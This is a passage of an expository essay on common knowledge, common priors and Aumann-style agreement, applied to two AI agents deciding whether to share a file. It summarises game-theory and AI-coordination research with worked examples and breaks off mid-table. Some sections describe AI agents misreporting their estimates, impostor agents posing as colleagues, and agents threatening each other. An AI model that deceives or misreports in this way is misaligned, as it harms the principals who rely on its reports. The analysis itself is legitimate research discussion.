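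**A simultaneous announcement.** The announcement in the muddy children puzzle works because the children hear it together and know that they do. Halpern and Moses note that it would not help if the speaker told each child the same thing in secret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the speaker and the listener must rely on each other's understanding. When the waiter admits that the spilled gravy was his fault, he must know that the guest will take his words in their usual sense and believe him.

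For A and B, an announcement could be a message in a channel that both monitor. A language model may still fail to take the message into account after it arrives. He and Yu point out that software that shortens a model's working text to fit a limit can remove evidence the model still needs. An agent that joined the channel late may also have missed the message. The company can test for both problems by asking each agent, before the exchange, what the announcement was. The agents should send their answers only to the company, because answers sent to each other would act as acknowledgements.

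The proof about unreliable messages doesn't rule out common knowledge that agents have from the start. Halpern and Moses compare this to the meaning of a red traffic light, which is common knowledge among licensed drivers because they all had to learn it. Similarly, before deployment, a company can build into both agents the rule that A shares whenever it has sent a notice and B shares whenever it has received one. The agents still need the notice to learn whether the rule applies to them.

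Morris and Shin show that committing to such a rule in advance restores coordination, even with endless acknowledgements. When the agents have the same principal, A's average payoff under the rule is 8.5. But if A hears nothing back, it expects to lose about 5.4 by obeying, so it would break the rule if it were free to choose. Expecting this, B might break it too. The rule therefore has to bind the agents, for example through ordinary software that sends the file automatically.

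Another solution in Morris and Shin is to give the agents the same interests. Suppose A and B each count a colleague's loss as their own, so an agent that withholds while its colleague shares also loses 20. Each should then share if it thinks there is at least a 0.4 chance that its colleague will. When A hears nothing, its probability is 0.49, which is now enough. These payoffs suit agents of one company better than the original ones, since the company bears the loss whichever agent's file is exposed.

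Rules are hardest to rely on when the agents come from different makers, because one maker can change its agent without telling the other. The agents may not even agree that a notice has a 5% chance of being lost. After sending a single notice, A should share only if it thinks the chance that the notice was lost is at most 1/3. If B wrongly believes that A's maker puts the chance at 40%, B will expect A to withhold and will withhold too, even though it received the notice and knows that they are colleagues. A assumes 5%, so it will share and lose 20.

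## Choosing starting probabilities for agents from different makers

Makers can also disagree about how likely a stranger is to be a colleague before anyone checks. Suppose A's maker puts this at 2% and B's maker puts it at 10%. Each agent then checks the other's credential, using a check that accepts 95% of colleagues and 1% of outsiders, and both checks succeed. A's posterior for a shared principal is

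(0.02 × 0.95)/(0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.01) = 0.019/0.0288 ≈ 0.66.

The same calculation gives B a posterior of 0.095/0.104, or about 0.91.

A withholds, because 0.66 is just below the threshold of 2/3 even if B is certain to share. B assumes that A also started from 0.10, so it expects a colleague to share whenever the colleague's own check succeeds, which happens 95% of the time. B's estimate of q is therefore 0.91 × 0.95, or about 0.87, so B shares its file and loses 20. If B had known A's prior, it would have withheld too, and both would have got 0.

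| Prior | Posterior after one successful check | Expected payoff from sharing, if a colleague shares whenever its own check succeeds | Posterior after two independent successful checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.66 | −1.2 | 0.995 |
| 0.06 | 0.86 | 4.5 | 0.998 |
| 0.10 | 0.91 | 6.0 | 0.999 |

Each successful check multiplies an agent's odds by 95, whatever its prior, so B's odds remain 5.4 times A's. After one successful check, only B's odds are above the threshold, but after two, both agents' odds are. However, a thief with a colleague's private key might pass both checks, so the second success may add little evidence. The makers may also disagree about the error rates. If an agent's maker thinks that outsiders pass as often as colleagues, the agent would never change its estimate.

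### Should rational agents start from the same probabilities?

Harsanyi thought that people should start from the same prior. Aumann repeats his argument that people's probabilities should differ only if their information differs. For example, A's maker may have counted 20 colleagues among 1,000 contacts, and B's maker 100 among another 1,000. On this view, the makers' starting probabilities of 0.02 and 0.10 are posteriors from different evidence. If the two samples come from the same kind of traffic, a maker that saw both would estimate 120/2,000, or 0.06. With that prior, both agents would share after one successful check.

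*Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory* (Hédoin, 2016) says that Harsanyi went further and proposed criteria, such as simplicity, for working out the one set of probabilities a rational person may hold.

A common prior also gives economists definite predictions. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, argues that rational players with a common prior, including one over their own choices, will play a correlated equilibrium. They act as if someone had drawn a combination of actions by lottery and privately told each player its own action, and no player could gain by disobeying. In Hédoin's example, two players can each yield or insist. Both get 4 if both yield and 0 if both insist. Otherwise the one that insists gets 5 and the other gets 1. Suppose the common prior gives probability 1/3 to each of the three combinations other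 than "both insist". A player told to yield thinks the other is equally likely to yield or insist, so it expects 2.5 whatever it does. A player told to insist knows that the other will yield, so it gets 5 by insisting and would get 4 by yielding.

Hellman reports that defenders of the common prior assumption often say that without it "anything is possible", because a modeller could explain any behaviour by picking suitable priors. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* disputes this and looks for results that hold even when priors differ.

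On the other side, Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists let people differ in what they want but not in their probabilities, when the standard theory derives both from people's choices. Hédoin also points to financial markets. If traders had a common prior, a seller who offered a share because she thought it was overpriced would reveal that opinion. The buyer would take it into account until neither wanted to trade, but people trade all the time.

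*Ambiguous Language and Differences in Beliefs* (Halpern and Kets, 2012) shows that agents with a common prior can still knowingly disagree if they interpret the same statement differently. For example, A's maker may count an agent as working for the company only if the company runs it, while B's maker also counts agents that the company has authorised. The agents then need a shared definition of "works for", and changing their priors would not help.

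Hédoin's own objection seems to me​ the most relevant to A and B.

Even if there were agreed criteria for choosing a rational prior, A should use them only if it thinks that B does too, because what A should expect of B depends on what B believes. Hédoin suggests that people may instead get a common prior from belonging to the same community, if their membership is common knowledge. For A and B, this is circular if the community is the company, because they are trying to find out whether they both belong to it. A wider community, such as all the agents in one public register, would avoid this circularity.

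### Whether there was ever a "before"

Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, criticizes the 1987 argument by considering two things a prior could be. It could describe beliefs that the players actually held at some earlier time. In that case, Gul argues, Bayesian reasoning doesn't require those beliefs to be the same, and it is odd for players to have had probabilities for their own future choices. Or there may have been no earlier time, and the model describes only what each player believes now about the others' beliefs. The prior is then just notation, so assuming that the players share it means little.

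Aumann answered that the earlier stage can be hypothetical. As Hédoin recounts, Aumann proved that the players must have a common prior if players with the same information always have the same probabilities and everyone updates by Bayes' rule. Hédoin objects that the condition about equal information just restates the common prior assumption. The proof makes the assumption clearer but gives no new reason to accept it.

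Unlike people, AI agents often have an earlier stage. A's maker trained it and wrote its instructions before it met anyone, so "what A believed before the evidence" can refer to a real version of A. Gul's reply still applies, since nothing forces two makers to give their agents the same beliefs at that stage. But the makers could choose to do so, while people cannot choose their own starting beliefs.

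### What an agent should think about the origin of its prior

*Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (Hanson, 2006) argues for common priors by considering how a single agent thinks about itself. If a woman believes that she inherited her optimism from her mother by chance, and that her brother could as easily have inherited it, then it seems irrational for her to expect better outcomes than he does just because she happened to be the one who inherited it.

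To make this precise, Hanson gives each agent a "pre-prior", a set of probabilities over both the facts and the priors that the agents might have received. His condition, called pre-rationality, is

q_i(E | p_1, …, p_N) = p_i(E).

Here E is any event, p_1 to p_N are the agents' priors, and q_i is agent i's pre-prior. The condition requires agent i's prior to equal its pre-prior updated on which prior each agent received.

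Suppose A learns that its maker tossed a coin to set A's prior probability of a shared principal at either 0.02 or 0.10. The coin has no connection with who contacts A, so A's pre-prior must give a shared principal the same probability after heads as after tails. Pre-rationality would then require A's prior to be the same in both cases. Because A's prior depends on the toss, A violates pre-rationality whichever way the coin fell.

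Hanson proves a similar result for swapped priors. If A thinks that swapping its prior with B's would not change how likely they are to share a principal, then both priors must assign the same probability to a shared principal. To keep its prior of 0.02 when B's is 0.10, A must believe that its own prior would have been higher in situations where colleagues were more common, and that B's prior adds nothing to what A's own prior already indicates.

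A could reasonably believe the first of these if its maker had counted contacts, but the second is hard to believe if B's maker had counted them too. Hanson treats such counts as information, which the agents should represent separately from their priors, and this is another reason to pool the records.

The condition does not require pre-priors to be common, so agents can still differ if they disagree about where their priors came from. A might think its maker measured carefully while B's maker guessed, and B might think the opposite. Hanson argues that people seldom have grounds for such a belief, since the laws of inheritance treat siblings alike. Makers are less alike than siblings, and one may actually have better data, so his argument is strongest against priors that are accidents of design. *Hansonian Pre-Rationality* gives the example of an AI whose drunk programmer set a parameter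 that makes it expect danger or good fortune everywhere.

Another limit of pre-rationality is that it shows only that A's beliefs don't fit together, not which number A should adopt after the coin toss. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* calls the idea "not clearly right", but important if it is. Few scholars have examined it. In a later post, *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson counted 17 citations in twelve years.

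### A bet that exposes different priors

A bet can show that A and B have different priors, wherever those priors came from. Before either agent checks a credential, somebody proposes that they trade a ticket that pays 1 if they have the same principal, at a price of 0.06. B thinks the ticket is worth 0.10, so it buys and expects to gain 0.04. A thinks it is worth 0.02, so it sells and also expects to gain 0.04. But the ticket only moves money between them, so any gain for one is a loss for the other.

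Guarino and Tsakas (2021), in *Common priors under endogenous uncertainty*, trace how economists including Stephen Morris, Dov Samet and Yossi Feinberg turned this idea into an exact test. With finitely many types, the agents lack a common prior if and only if there is a zero-sum bet from which every type of every agent expects to gain.

Half of this is easy to prove. If there were a common prior, we could use it to average each agent's expected gain over all its types. Both averages would be positive, but they would have to sum to zero, which is impossible. The other half uses geometry. The priors that could have led to A's posteriors form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two of them is also in the set. The same is true of B's. If the two sets have no prior in common, a plane separates them, and its coefficients give the payments of a bet that both agents would accept.

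The test requires every type to accept because differences in information can otherwise look like differences in priors. Suppose both agents start from 0.06, and A alone has checked B's credential and found it valid. A then values the ticket at 0.86 and offers to buy it for 0.10. B would expect to profit at that price if it learned nothing from the offer. But B knows that A would make the offer only after a successful check, so B refuses. The type of A whose check failed would not buy the ticket either, so the bet fails the test.

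Bets about what the agents will do can also change what they do. If A held a ticket that paid 20 whenever A shared and B did not, the ticket would cover A's loss, so A might share because of the bet. Guarino and Tsakas therefore allow only bets whose expected value to an agent doesn't depend on the agent's own action.

They also show that a common prior over actions can have strange implications. In their example, Ann and Bob each choose between two actions, and each thinks the other is equally likely to choose either. A common prior that puts all its weight on two of the four combinations fits these beliefs. But under that prior, Ann becomes certain of Bob's action as soon as she chooses her own, although she has learned nothing about him. Guarino and Tsakas prove that some common prior avoids this effect exactly when there is no bet of the permitted kind that both would accept. For A and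 B, it is simpler to bet only on who works for whom, which neither can change.

### When a threat depends on a wrong guess

In *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, Clifton (2020) considers AI agents that different developers deploy to act for them over a long period. The developers face a "prior selection problem" because many priors are reasonable, particularly about private information, and agents with conflicting priors can seriously harm each other.

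In Clifton's example, one agent threatens another to obtain resources, and the target doesn't know whether the threatener has committed to carrying out the threat. To replace Clifton's symbols with numbers, suppose the target loses 3 if it gives in and 10 if the threat is carried out. If the target's credence (its probability that the threatener is committed) is c, it loses 10c on average by refusing, so it gives in only if c is above 0.3.

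Suppose also that uncommitted agents bluff. If they didn't, any threat would prove that the threatener was committed, and the target's credence in that would jump to 1. If committed and uncommitted agents make threats equally often, the target's credence stays at its prior after a threat. An agent that can commit does so only if it expects the target to give in.

| Threatener's estimate of the target's credence | Target's actual credence | What happens if the threatener can commit |
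|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | the target refuses, the threat is carried out and the target loses 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | the target gives in and loses 3 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | there is no threat |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | there is no threat, though one would have worked |

Only the top row ends in disaster, which is bad for the threatener as well. A common prior rules it out, but it would be enough for the threatener to know the target's credence. If the threatener knew that this was 0.2, it would not commit itself, even if it disagreed with that number. Agreement doesn't always protect the target, though, because the target pays 3 if the agents agree on 0.5.

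### Agreeing on a prior, or managing without one

Clifton's most thorough remedy is for the developers to build a single agent together. They could also keep separate agents but coordinate their designs, so that every agent draws the same probabilities from the same public information. Since he thinks either may be unrealistic, he also suggests a narrower agreement in which the agents use a fixed procedure to set a common prior, but only in dangerous encounters.

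The procedure cannot simply average the agents' reports, because neither report is reliable. In the top row of the table, honest reports of 0.5 from the threatener and 0.2 from the target would average 0.35, and a target that adopted this figure would give in and lose 3. If the target reported 0 instead, the average would be 0.25, and the threatener would have no reason to commit. The target therefore gains by understating its credence, while the threatener has an incentive to overstate its own.

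Clifton proposes that the developers agree in advance on a formula that measures how well a probability fits data both agents can see. The agents then adopt the probability that fits best, without reporting anything. For A and B, the data could be a shared log of 2,000 earlier contacts, of which 120 were with colleagues. Under the usual formulas, such as the average squared error, the best fit would be 0.06. The agents can still disagree about which contacts are relevant, so the developers have to agree on that too. They also have to protect the log, since an outsider could fill it with staged contacts. Clifton leaves open how an agent should decide whether an encounter is dangerous enough to use the procedure.

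Even a common prior would not ensure coordination. Two teams might each train their agents to behave fairly but settle on different equilibria, so the agents fail to coordinate when they interact. Clifton calls this the equilibrium selection problem.

One commenter on the post argued that the real problem is that agents don't know their partners, and that if even one agent knew exactly whom it was dealing with, no agent would carry out a threat. The numbers above support this. A threatener that knew the target's credence would not make a threat that was bound to fail, and a target that knew the threatener was committed would give in and lose 3 instead of 10. Another commenter replied that agents can know a lot about each other and still fail to coordinate.

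The disagreement depends partly on what "knowing one's partner" includes. A credential may identify B's principal to A without revealing B's prior, which is part of B's type. If the phrase covers the whole type, the commenter is right that knowledge prevents the worst result. But in the file exchange, agents who know each other's priors can still do worse than agents who share one. If A has a prior of 0.02, B has 0.10 and each knows the other's, both withhold and get 0. With a common prior of 0.06, both could share and get 10.

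A designer may also be able to choose rules that don't depend on what agents believe about each other. Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *Knowledge-Based Mechanisms*, study designers who know some facts about the participants but cannot assign probabilities to other facts, such as the participants' beliefs about one another. They give conditions under which the rule that performs best in the worst case ignores those other facts. For some votes between two options, for example, that rule is a form of majority voting in which each person's best choice is to vote honestly, whatever they expect others to do.

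For A and B, a trusted service could hold both files and release them only if both agents had deposited one and the service had confirmed a shared principal. An agent would then lose nothing if a colleague failed to deposit. But errors in the service's check would still make priors matter. With the error rates used above, and outsiders that always deposit, an agent with a prior of 0.02 would expect

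0.02 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.98 × 0.01 × 20 = −0.006,

so it would just barely refuse. If the service wrongly accepted only 0.1% of outsiders, depositing would be worthwhile for any agent with a prior above about 0.2%. Priors of 0.02 and 0.10 would then lead to the same choice.

### Does shared training give agents a common prior?

Agents might also have similar priors without any agreement, because their makers train them on much of the same text or build them on the same base model. Recent studies find that language models closely resemble each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would match only a third of the time.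 Models from the same provider made more similar errors, but large, accurate models had highly correlated errors even across providers.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in questions with no single right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, they asked each of 25 models 50 times to write a metaphor about time. The answers fell into two main groups. Most compared time to a river, and the rest compared it to a weaver.

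These results make it plausible that two makers' agents share many assumptions, but they are weak evidence that the agents have the common prior that A and B need. The studies compare answers, and agents with different probabilities can give the same answer. If asked whether an unknown agent is a colleague, an agent with a prior of 0.02 and one with a prior of 0.10 would both say no, but after one successful check, only the one with the higher prior would share its file.

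A model's general training also does not establish how often a particular company's agents meet each other. An agent's estimate is more likely to come from its operator's instructions or its own records, which can differ even between agents running on the same model. Harsanyi would call this a difference in information, which the agents could remove by exchanging what they were told. Differences caused by each maker's further training are harder to remove this way, because that training may change an agent's probabilities without leaving a record of why.

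Two copies of one model with the same instructions and records are the best case for a shared prior. Even then, B can rely on A having the same prior only if B knows that A is such a copy. Software attestation could help show this.

Agents with similar priors can also reach opposite conclusions in rare situations. In *Agreeing to Disagree with Lexicographic Prior Beliefs*, Bach and Perea study agents that have a main prior and a series of fallback priors, each used when something happens that the earlier ones ruled out. If the agents differ slightly in just one fallback, however far down the series, their posteriors can be completely opposed even when those posteriors are common knowledge between them. For instance, two agents might agree in every ordinary exchange but draw opposite conclusions when they learn that somebody has broken into the company's identity provider.

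Shared training can also give both agents the same mistaken prior. Suppose A and B both start from 0.10, but only 1% of contacts are with colleagues. After a successful check, each puts the chance of a shared principal at 0.91, when it is actually 0.49. Both share, and each loses about 6 on average. Comparing their estimates would not reveal the mistake, because they are identical.

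## Exchanging estimates until the agents agree

Two agents with the same prior can still reach different estimates, because each has seen evidence the other hasn't. Sending all the evidence would fix this, but some of it may be confidential. Suppose A and B instead share only their estimates of the probability that they have the same principal. Aumann proved in 1976 that if two agents have a common prior and their estimates are common knowledge, the estimates must be equal.

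### Why the estimates must be equal

In this example, nine states, numbered 1 to 9, are equally likely, and A and B have the same principal only in states 3 and 4. A learns from its evidence whether the state is in {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} or {7, 8, 9}. B learns from its evidence whether the state is in {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} or {9}. Each agent's groups form its information partition.

Aumann's test for common knowledge, described earlier, starts with the true state and keeps adding any state that A or B could not rule out in a state already listed. Running the test from each state sorts the states into blocks. These are the smallest blocks that keep each of A's groups and each of B's groups whole, so they form the finest partition that both agents' partitions refine. In this example, the groups overlap enough to join all nine states into a single block.

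The proof has four steps.

1. Let K be the block that contains the true state. K consists of whole groups of A's, with nothing left over.
2. If A's estimate is common knowledge, A has the same estimate, a, in every one of those groups.
3. In each group G, the probability that G occurs and the principal is shared is therefore a × P(G). Adding up the groups gives a × P(K) for the whole block, so a is simply the probability of a shared principal given K.
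4. K also consists of whole groups of B's, so the same argument shows that B's estimate is the probability of a shared principal given K. The two estimates are equal.

School marks work the same way. If every class in a school averages 60, the whole school averages 60, so nobody could sort the same pupils into different classes that all average 70.

In state 1, A's estimate is 1/3 and B's is 1/2. As in Aumann's counterexample, each agent can work out the other's estimate, but the estimates are not common knowledge. This is because A's estimate would be 0 in states 7 to 9, which are in the same block as state 1.

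Agents that rely on imperfect messages may reach only common p-belief. Monderer and Samet proved that if the two estimates are common p-belief, they differ by at most 2(1 − p). The proof repeats the averaging with a small error. Let C be the event that the estimates are common p-belief, and take all of A's groups in which A gives C a probability of at least p. A's estimate is a in each of these groups, so the probability of a shared principal across all of them is a. Together, these groups contain C, and C makes up at least a fraction p of their total probability, so the probability of a shared principal given C is within 1 − p of a. It is within 1 − p of B's estimate for the same reason.

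In the directory notes example, p was 0.9, so the bound is 0.2. The agents' estimates could then be 0.6 and 0.8, which fall on opposite sides of the 2/3 threshold for sharing. At p = 0.99, the estimates can differ by at most 0.02.

### Which assumptions A and B might break

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Both agents start from the same prior | their makers chose different priors |
| Each knows what the other would have learned in every state | B consults a database that A has never heard of |
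| Both update by Bayes' rule | one agent gives too little weight to unwelcome evidence |
| Both mean the same thing by "same principal" | one counts who runs an agent, the other who authorised it |
| Both report their estimates truthfully, and this is common knowledge | a rival's agent gains from a false report |

The first four assumptions can fail even between colleagues, if their agents come from different makers. Having different principals most directly threatens the assumption of honesty, because the principals may want different things from the exchange.

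A designer can in principle always meet the second assumption by adding states, as explained earlier, but must then list every source B might have consulted. As for the third, Aumann noted that people who respect each other's judgement often keep disagreeing. He thought this might be evidence against common priors, but that it could also mean people suspect each other of systematic bias.

Agents can interpret the same announcement differently without noticing. In one version of the model by Halpern and Kets, each agent assumes that everyone else reads an announcement the same way it does, so it thinks its own reading has become common knowledge. They also show that a modeller can always redescribe such a disagreement as a difference in priors, but cannot always do the reverse.

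### Taking turns to announce an estimate

If the agents know each other's estimates but still differ, they can keep exchanging estimates. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) analyses an exchange in which the agents take turns announcing their current estimates. The listener rules out every state in which the speaker would have announced a different number, recalculates, and replies. In the nine-state example, if the true state is 1 and A speaks first, the exchange runs as follows.

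| Speaker | Estimate | What the announcement rules out |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | states 7, 8 and 9, where A would have announced 0 |
| B | 1/2 | states 5 and 6, where B would have announced 0 |
| A | 1/3 | state 4, where A would have announced 1 |
| B | 1/3 | nothing more |

At first, B considers states 1 to 4 possible. The agents share a principal in two of these four states, so B estimates 1/2. When A hears this estimate and still says 1/3, B learns that the state is not 4 and lowers its estimate to 1/3.

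Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that such an exchange always ends in agreement if there are finitely many states. Aaronson explains that as long as the estimates differ, some announcement must split at least one agent's group of possible states into smaller groups. The groups never merge, because the agents forget nothing, so with finitely many states the splitting has to stop.

An estimate doesn't show how much evidence is behind it, which can make the exchange longer. In Aumann's illustration, two people consider every bias of a coin equally likely, and each tosses it once in private. One gets heads and estimates the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. The other gets tails and estimates it at 1/3. After comparing estimates, both know there was one head and one tail, so they move to 1/2. But they would have announced the same 2/3 and 1/3 if each had tossed the coin four times and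 one had got three heads and the other had got one. If neither knows how many tosses the other made, they may need further rounds to agree.

### Agreement that leaves information unused

In the nine-state example, the agents end up with the estimate they would have reached by sharing all their evidence, but this doesn't always happen. Suppose that A and B each work for company X or Y with equal probability, independently of each other. Each agent knows its own principal and thinks there is a 1/2 chance that the other's is the same. Each would announce 1/2 whichever company it worked for, so neither learns anything from the other's announcement. They agree at once, their estimates are common knowledge, and both withhold. If they had named their companies instead, and could trust each other, they would have known whether they had the same principal.

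According to Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, such cases are rare. With probability 1, a single step of their exchange brings the agents to the estimate they would have reached by sharing their information directly. If 60% of agents in the example worked for X, for instance, an agent from X would announce 0.6 and an agent from Y would announce 0.4. B could then infer A's principal from its first estimate and reply with 0 or 1. Exact symmetry may still be more common in practice than this result suggests, because designers like round numbers and often give every option the same prior.

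Agents can also stop exchanging estimates too early. In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) construct exchanges in which both agents announce the same number and then both move to another. One of these exchanges, scaled to whole numbers, has 80 equally likely cases. The table shows in how many cases the agents have the same principal and in how many they have different ones.

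| | B has evidence 1 | B has evidence 2 | B has evidence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A has evidence 1 | 9 same, 3 different | none | 24 different |
| A has evidence 2 | none | 3 same | 9 different |
| A has evidence 3 | 24 different | 8 same | none |

Suppose both agents have evidence 1. A announces 1/4, and B learns nothing from this because A's estimate would be 1/4 in any row. B also announces 1/4. Because B would have announced 1 with evidence 2 and 0 with evidence 3, A now knows that B has evidence 1. In 9 of the 12 remaining cases the agents have the same principal, so A raises its estimate to 3/4, and B then does the same. The agents would have withheld if they had stopped when both said 1/4, but two more messages bring them above the 2/3 threshold.

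The 2023 paper proves that almost any finite series of estimates could be the start of a rational exchange. The agents may repeat two conflicting numbers many times before one changes its estimate, or move away from the final answer before they approach it. The only exception is that if one agent announces 0 or 1, the other must agree immediately. A company therefore usually can't tell from just the numbers in a single transcript whether its agents reasoned well.

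A large set of transcripts is more useful. Aaronson notes that a rational agent cannot predict the direction in which its own opinion will change. He says the same of the other agent's next opinion, but the second claim holds only for a listener who knows nothing beyond the announcements. In the nine-state exchange, A knows that B will answer 1/2, which is above A's own 1/3. A listener who has heard only A's 1/3 thinks the state is one of 1 to 6, and so expects B to announce 1/2 with probability 2/3 and 0 with probability 1/3, which averages to 1/3.

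The company can use this as a test. When A opens with 0.3, B's replies should average about 0.3. If they average 0.45 over many exchanges, the agents have different priors, their shared prior is wrong, or at least one of them is updating badly or misreporting.

### How many messages agreement takes

Exact agreement may take many rounds when there are many states, but A and B don't need it. Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005) gives an upper bound on the number of messages two agents with a common prior need to bring their estimates within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. Nayebi's *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025) reports this bound as on the order of 1/(δε²), however many states there are.

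This bound follows from the averages in the last example. If B's reply b averages to A's announcement a, then the average of b² exceeds the average of a² by the average of (b − a)². So each message raises the average square by at least δε² as long as the agents are more than ε apart with probability at least δ. The square of a probability cannot exceed 1, so after at most 1/(δε²) messages the agents must be within ε of each other with probability more than 1 − δ. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the limit is 2,000 messages. Halving ε would quadruple it, and halving δ would double it.

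The probability 1 − δ is taken over all the encounters the agents might have, which matters when colleagues are rare. If only 6% of encounters are with colleagues, a δ of 0.05 allows the agents to disagree in five out of six of those encounters. A designer who cares about colleagues should choose a δ well below the prior probability of meeting one.

Nayebi studies what happens without a common prior. In this model, N agents, some human and some artificial, have M tasks. Each task has at most D possible states and one quantity, between 0 and 1, that the agents must estimate. Every agent has its own prior for each task. The agents succeed if, on every task, their estimates are within ε of each other, and the probability of any failure is at most δ. Nayebi's procedure first has the agents exchange messages until a single prior could account for all their beliefs, and then continues from that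 prior. It needs at most on the order of

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)

messages. For two agents and one task, this reduces to the order of D + 1/(ε²δ²), so the number of states matters again. The same bound holds if the agents report only whether their estimates are high, medium or low.

Nayebi also proves that in some cases no procedure can succeed with fewer than about MN² log(1/ε) bits, even if the agents have a common prior. In these cases, each agent holds a private number, and the quantity they estimate depends on the sum of these numbers. An agent that sends t bits can distinguish at most 2^t possibilities, so if it sends too few, the other agent's estimate will usually be too far off. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, one pair of agents needs at least 6 bits for one task.

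| Change | Effect on the lower bound | Effect on the two terms of the upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many tasks | 2 times | 2 times and 8 times |
| Twice as many agents | 4 times | 4 times and 128 times |
| Twice as many states | none | 2 times and none |

The table shows a large gap between the lower and upper bounds for large groups, although the lower bound counts bits and the upper bound counts messages. Nayebi narrows the gap for procedures in which each bit can change the relative likelihood of any two states by only a limited factor. These procedures need on the order of MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)) bits in the worst case, where ν measures how far the agents' beliefs are from fitting a common prior.

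A and B have one question to settle, so the main concern is the number of states. With the 48 types per agent counted earlier, there are 2,304 states, which is manageable. But each additional yes-or-no fact doubles that number, and twenty more would bring it to about 2.4 billion.

Nayebi's bounds for agents with limited computing power are far larger, but they are hard to interpret. In one example, two agents have a common prior and a single task with one possible state, and they need only agree within 1/2. The formula gives about 10 to the power of 10^13 basic operations, even though the agents have nothing to disagree about. The figure therefore reflects the looseness of the general formula rather than the difficulty of agreeing. Another result, a lower bound, grows exponentially with the number of states, but it applies only to one family of procedures, which estimate beliefs by random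 sampling.

Even without a common prior, Nayebi assumes that each agent knows the others' initial information partitions, so A must know what B would have learned in every possible state. Agents with limited computing power must also be able to sample from each other's priors. Two teams at one company could arrange this, but rival companies would have little reason to. The model leaves out agents that misreport on purpose, and Nayebi expects that such agents would only make agreement harder.

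### When the speaker's own principal is in question

Aumann's theorem applies to two people who tell each other their estimates "and trust each other". An agent A that is trying to find out whether agent B works for the same company cannot assume that trust, because a rival's agent would gain by posing as a colleague.

Game theorists call a message cheap talk if sending it doesn't itself reduce the sender's payoff and the listener can't check it. Suppose B says "I work for your company", and every rival's agent wants A's file. If this claim raised A's estimate enough to make A share the file, every rival's agent would make the same claim. But a claim that impostors make as readily as colleagues cannot raise A's estimate.

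Announcing a number instead of a claim doesn't stop a rival's agent from posing as a colleague, because it can work out which estimate a colleague would announce at each step and announce the same one. If A follows the rules of the exchange and assumes that B is honest, A can end up worse off than if they had never talked. Suppose half of the agents that contact A are colleagues, and colleagues always share. If A believes every agent that claims to be a colleague, it gains 10 half the time and loses 20 half the time, for an average loss of 5. It would have got 0 by withholding.

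The order of speaking can make this worse. In the example where 60% of agents work for X, A's opening estimate of 0.6 reveals that A works for X. If B works for a rival, it can then reply with 1, as if it worked for X too. Under the rules for honest agents, A must accept a claim of certainty at once, so it wrongly concludes that B works for X.

Cheap talk carries information in some situations. If B admits that it works for a rival, A can believe it, because a colleague would have nothing to gain by saying so. A can also believe a claim to be a colleague if outsiders don't want the file, for example because their companies would be fined for receiving it. Some agents might also refuse to lie. If half of the agents that contact A are colleagues, and half of the rest would admit to being outsiders, a claim to be a colleague raises A's estimate to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25), or 2/3. That is just enough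 for A to share with agents that always share with colleagues. But a company that wants the file can choose an agent that lies, so A shouldn't assume that half of the outsiders will stay honest.

**Costly messages.** A cost can make a claim believable if it falls more heavily on impostors than on colleagues. A refundable deposit can do this. Suppose a rival's agent would gain 15 from the file and a colleague would gain 10. B deposits 40 with a party that both agents trust, and loses it if a later audit finds that B is an outsider. The audit catches half of all outsiders and wrongly accuses 1% of colleagues. A rival's agent would lose 20 on average, which is more than it would gain, so it stays away. A colleague would lose only 0.4 on average, so it pays the deposit, and A can infer that B is a colleague. A flat fee may not work as well, because here it would have to exceed 15 to keep the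 rival's agent away, and a colleague wouldn't pay that much.

A can use evidence it can verify, such as a signed credential, without assuming that B is honest. The check from the previous section accepts 95% of colleagues and 1% of outsiders, so if B passes, A's estimate that B is a colleague rises from 0.5 to 0.99. If A knows that colleagues nearly always have a valid credential and B fails the check, the estimate falls to about 0.05, whatever B says.

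A and B should therefore each check whom the other works for before they exchange estimates on questions such as whether a third agent, C, is also a colleague. Even a shared principal doesn't guarantee honest estimates. If the company rewards A and B separately for the clients they win, either might understate the chance that C is a colleague to keep the other from working with C.

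## Beliefs about beliefs that refer back to themselves

To predict whether B will share, A has to consider what B believes about A, and B's belief is partly about A's prediction. A's belief is therefore partly about itself. Circular references like this can be contradictory, as in the sentence "this sentence is false", which contradicts itself whether we assume it is true or false. But many are harmless, including the one in common knowledge.

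### Common knowledge as a state that includes itself

Earlier sections described common knowledge as an endless chain of agents knowing what each other know. The philosopher Gilbert Harman proposed a shorter, circular definition, which Jon Barwise later made precise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it with the waiter who admits spilling the gravy. After he speaks, he and the guest are in a setting where both have heard the admission and both know that they are in this setting. In general, common knowledge of a fact is the state in which everyone knows both the fact and that this state holds. In symbols,

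X = K(E ∩ X).

Here E is the set of situations in which the fact is true, and K(Y) is the set of situations in which everyone knows that the situation is in Y. A set X that satisfies the equation is a fixed point, because the operation on the right leaves it unchanged.

A constructed example with four situations shows how to find it.

| Situation | What A has received | What B has received |
|---|---|---|
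| 1. Same company | an announcement of this in a channel that both monitor | the same announcement |
| 2. Same company | a note that says so and adds that B has a note | a note that says so |
| 3. Same company | nothing | a note that says so |
| 4. Different companies | nothing | nothing |

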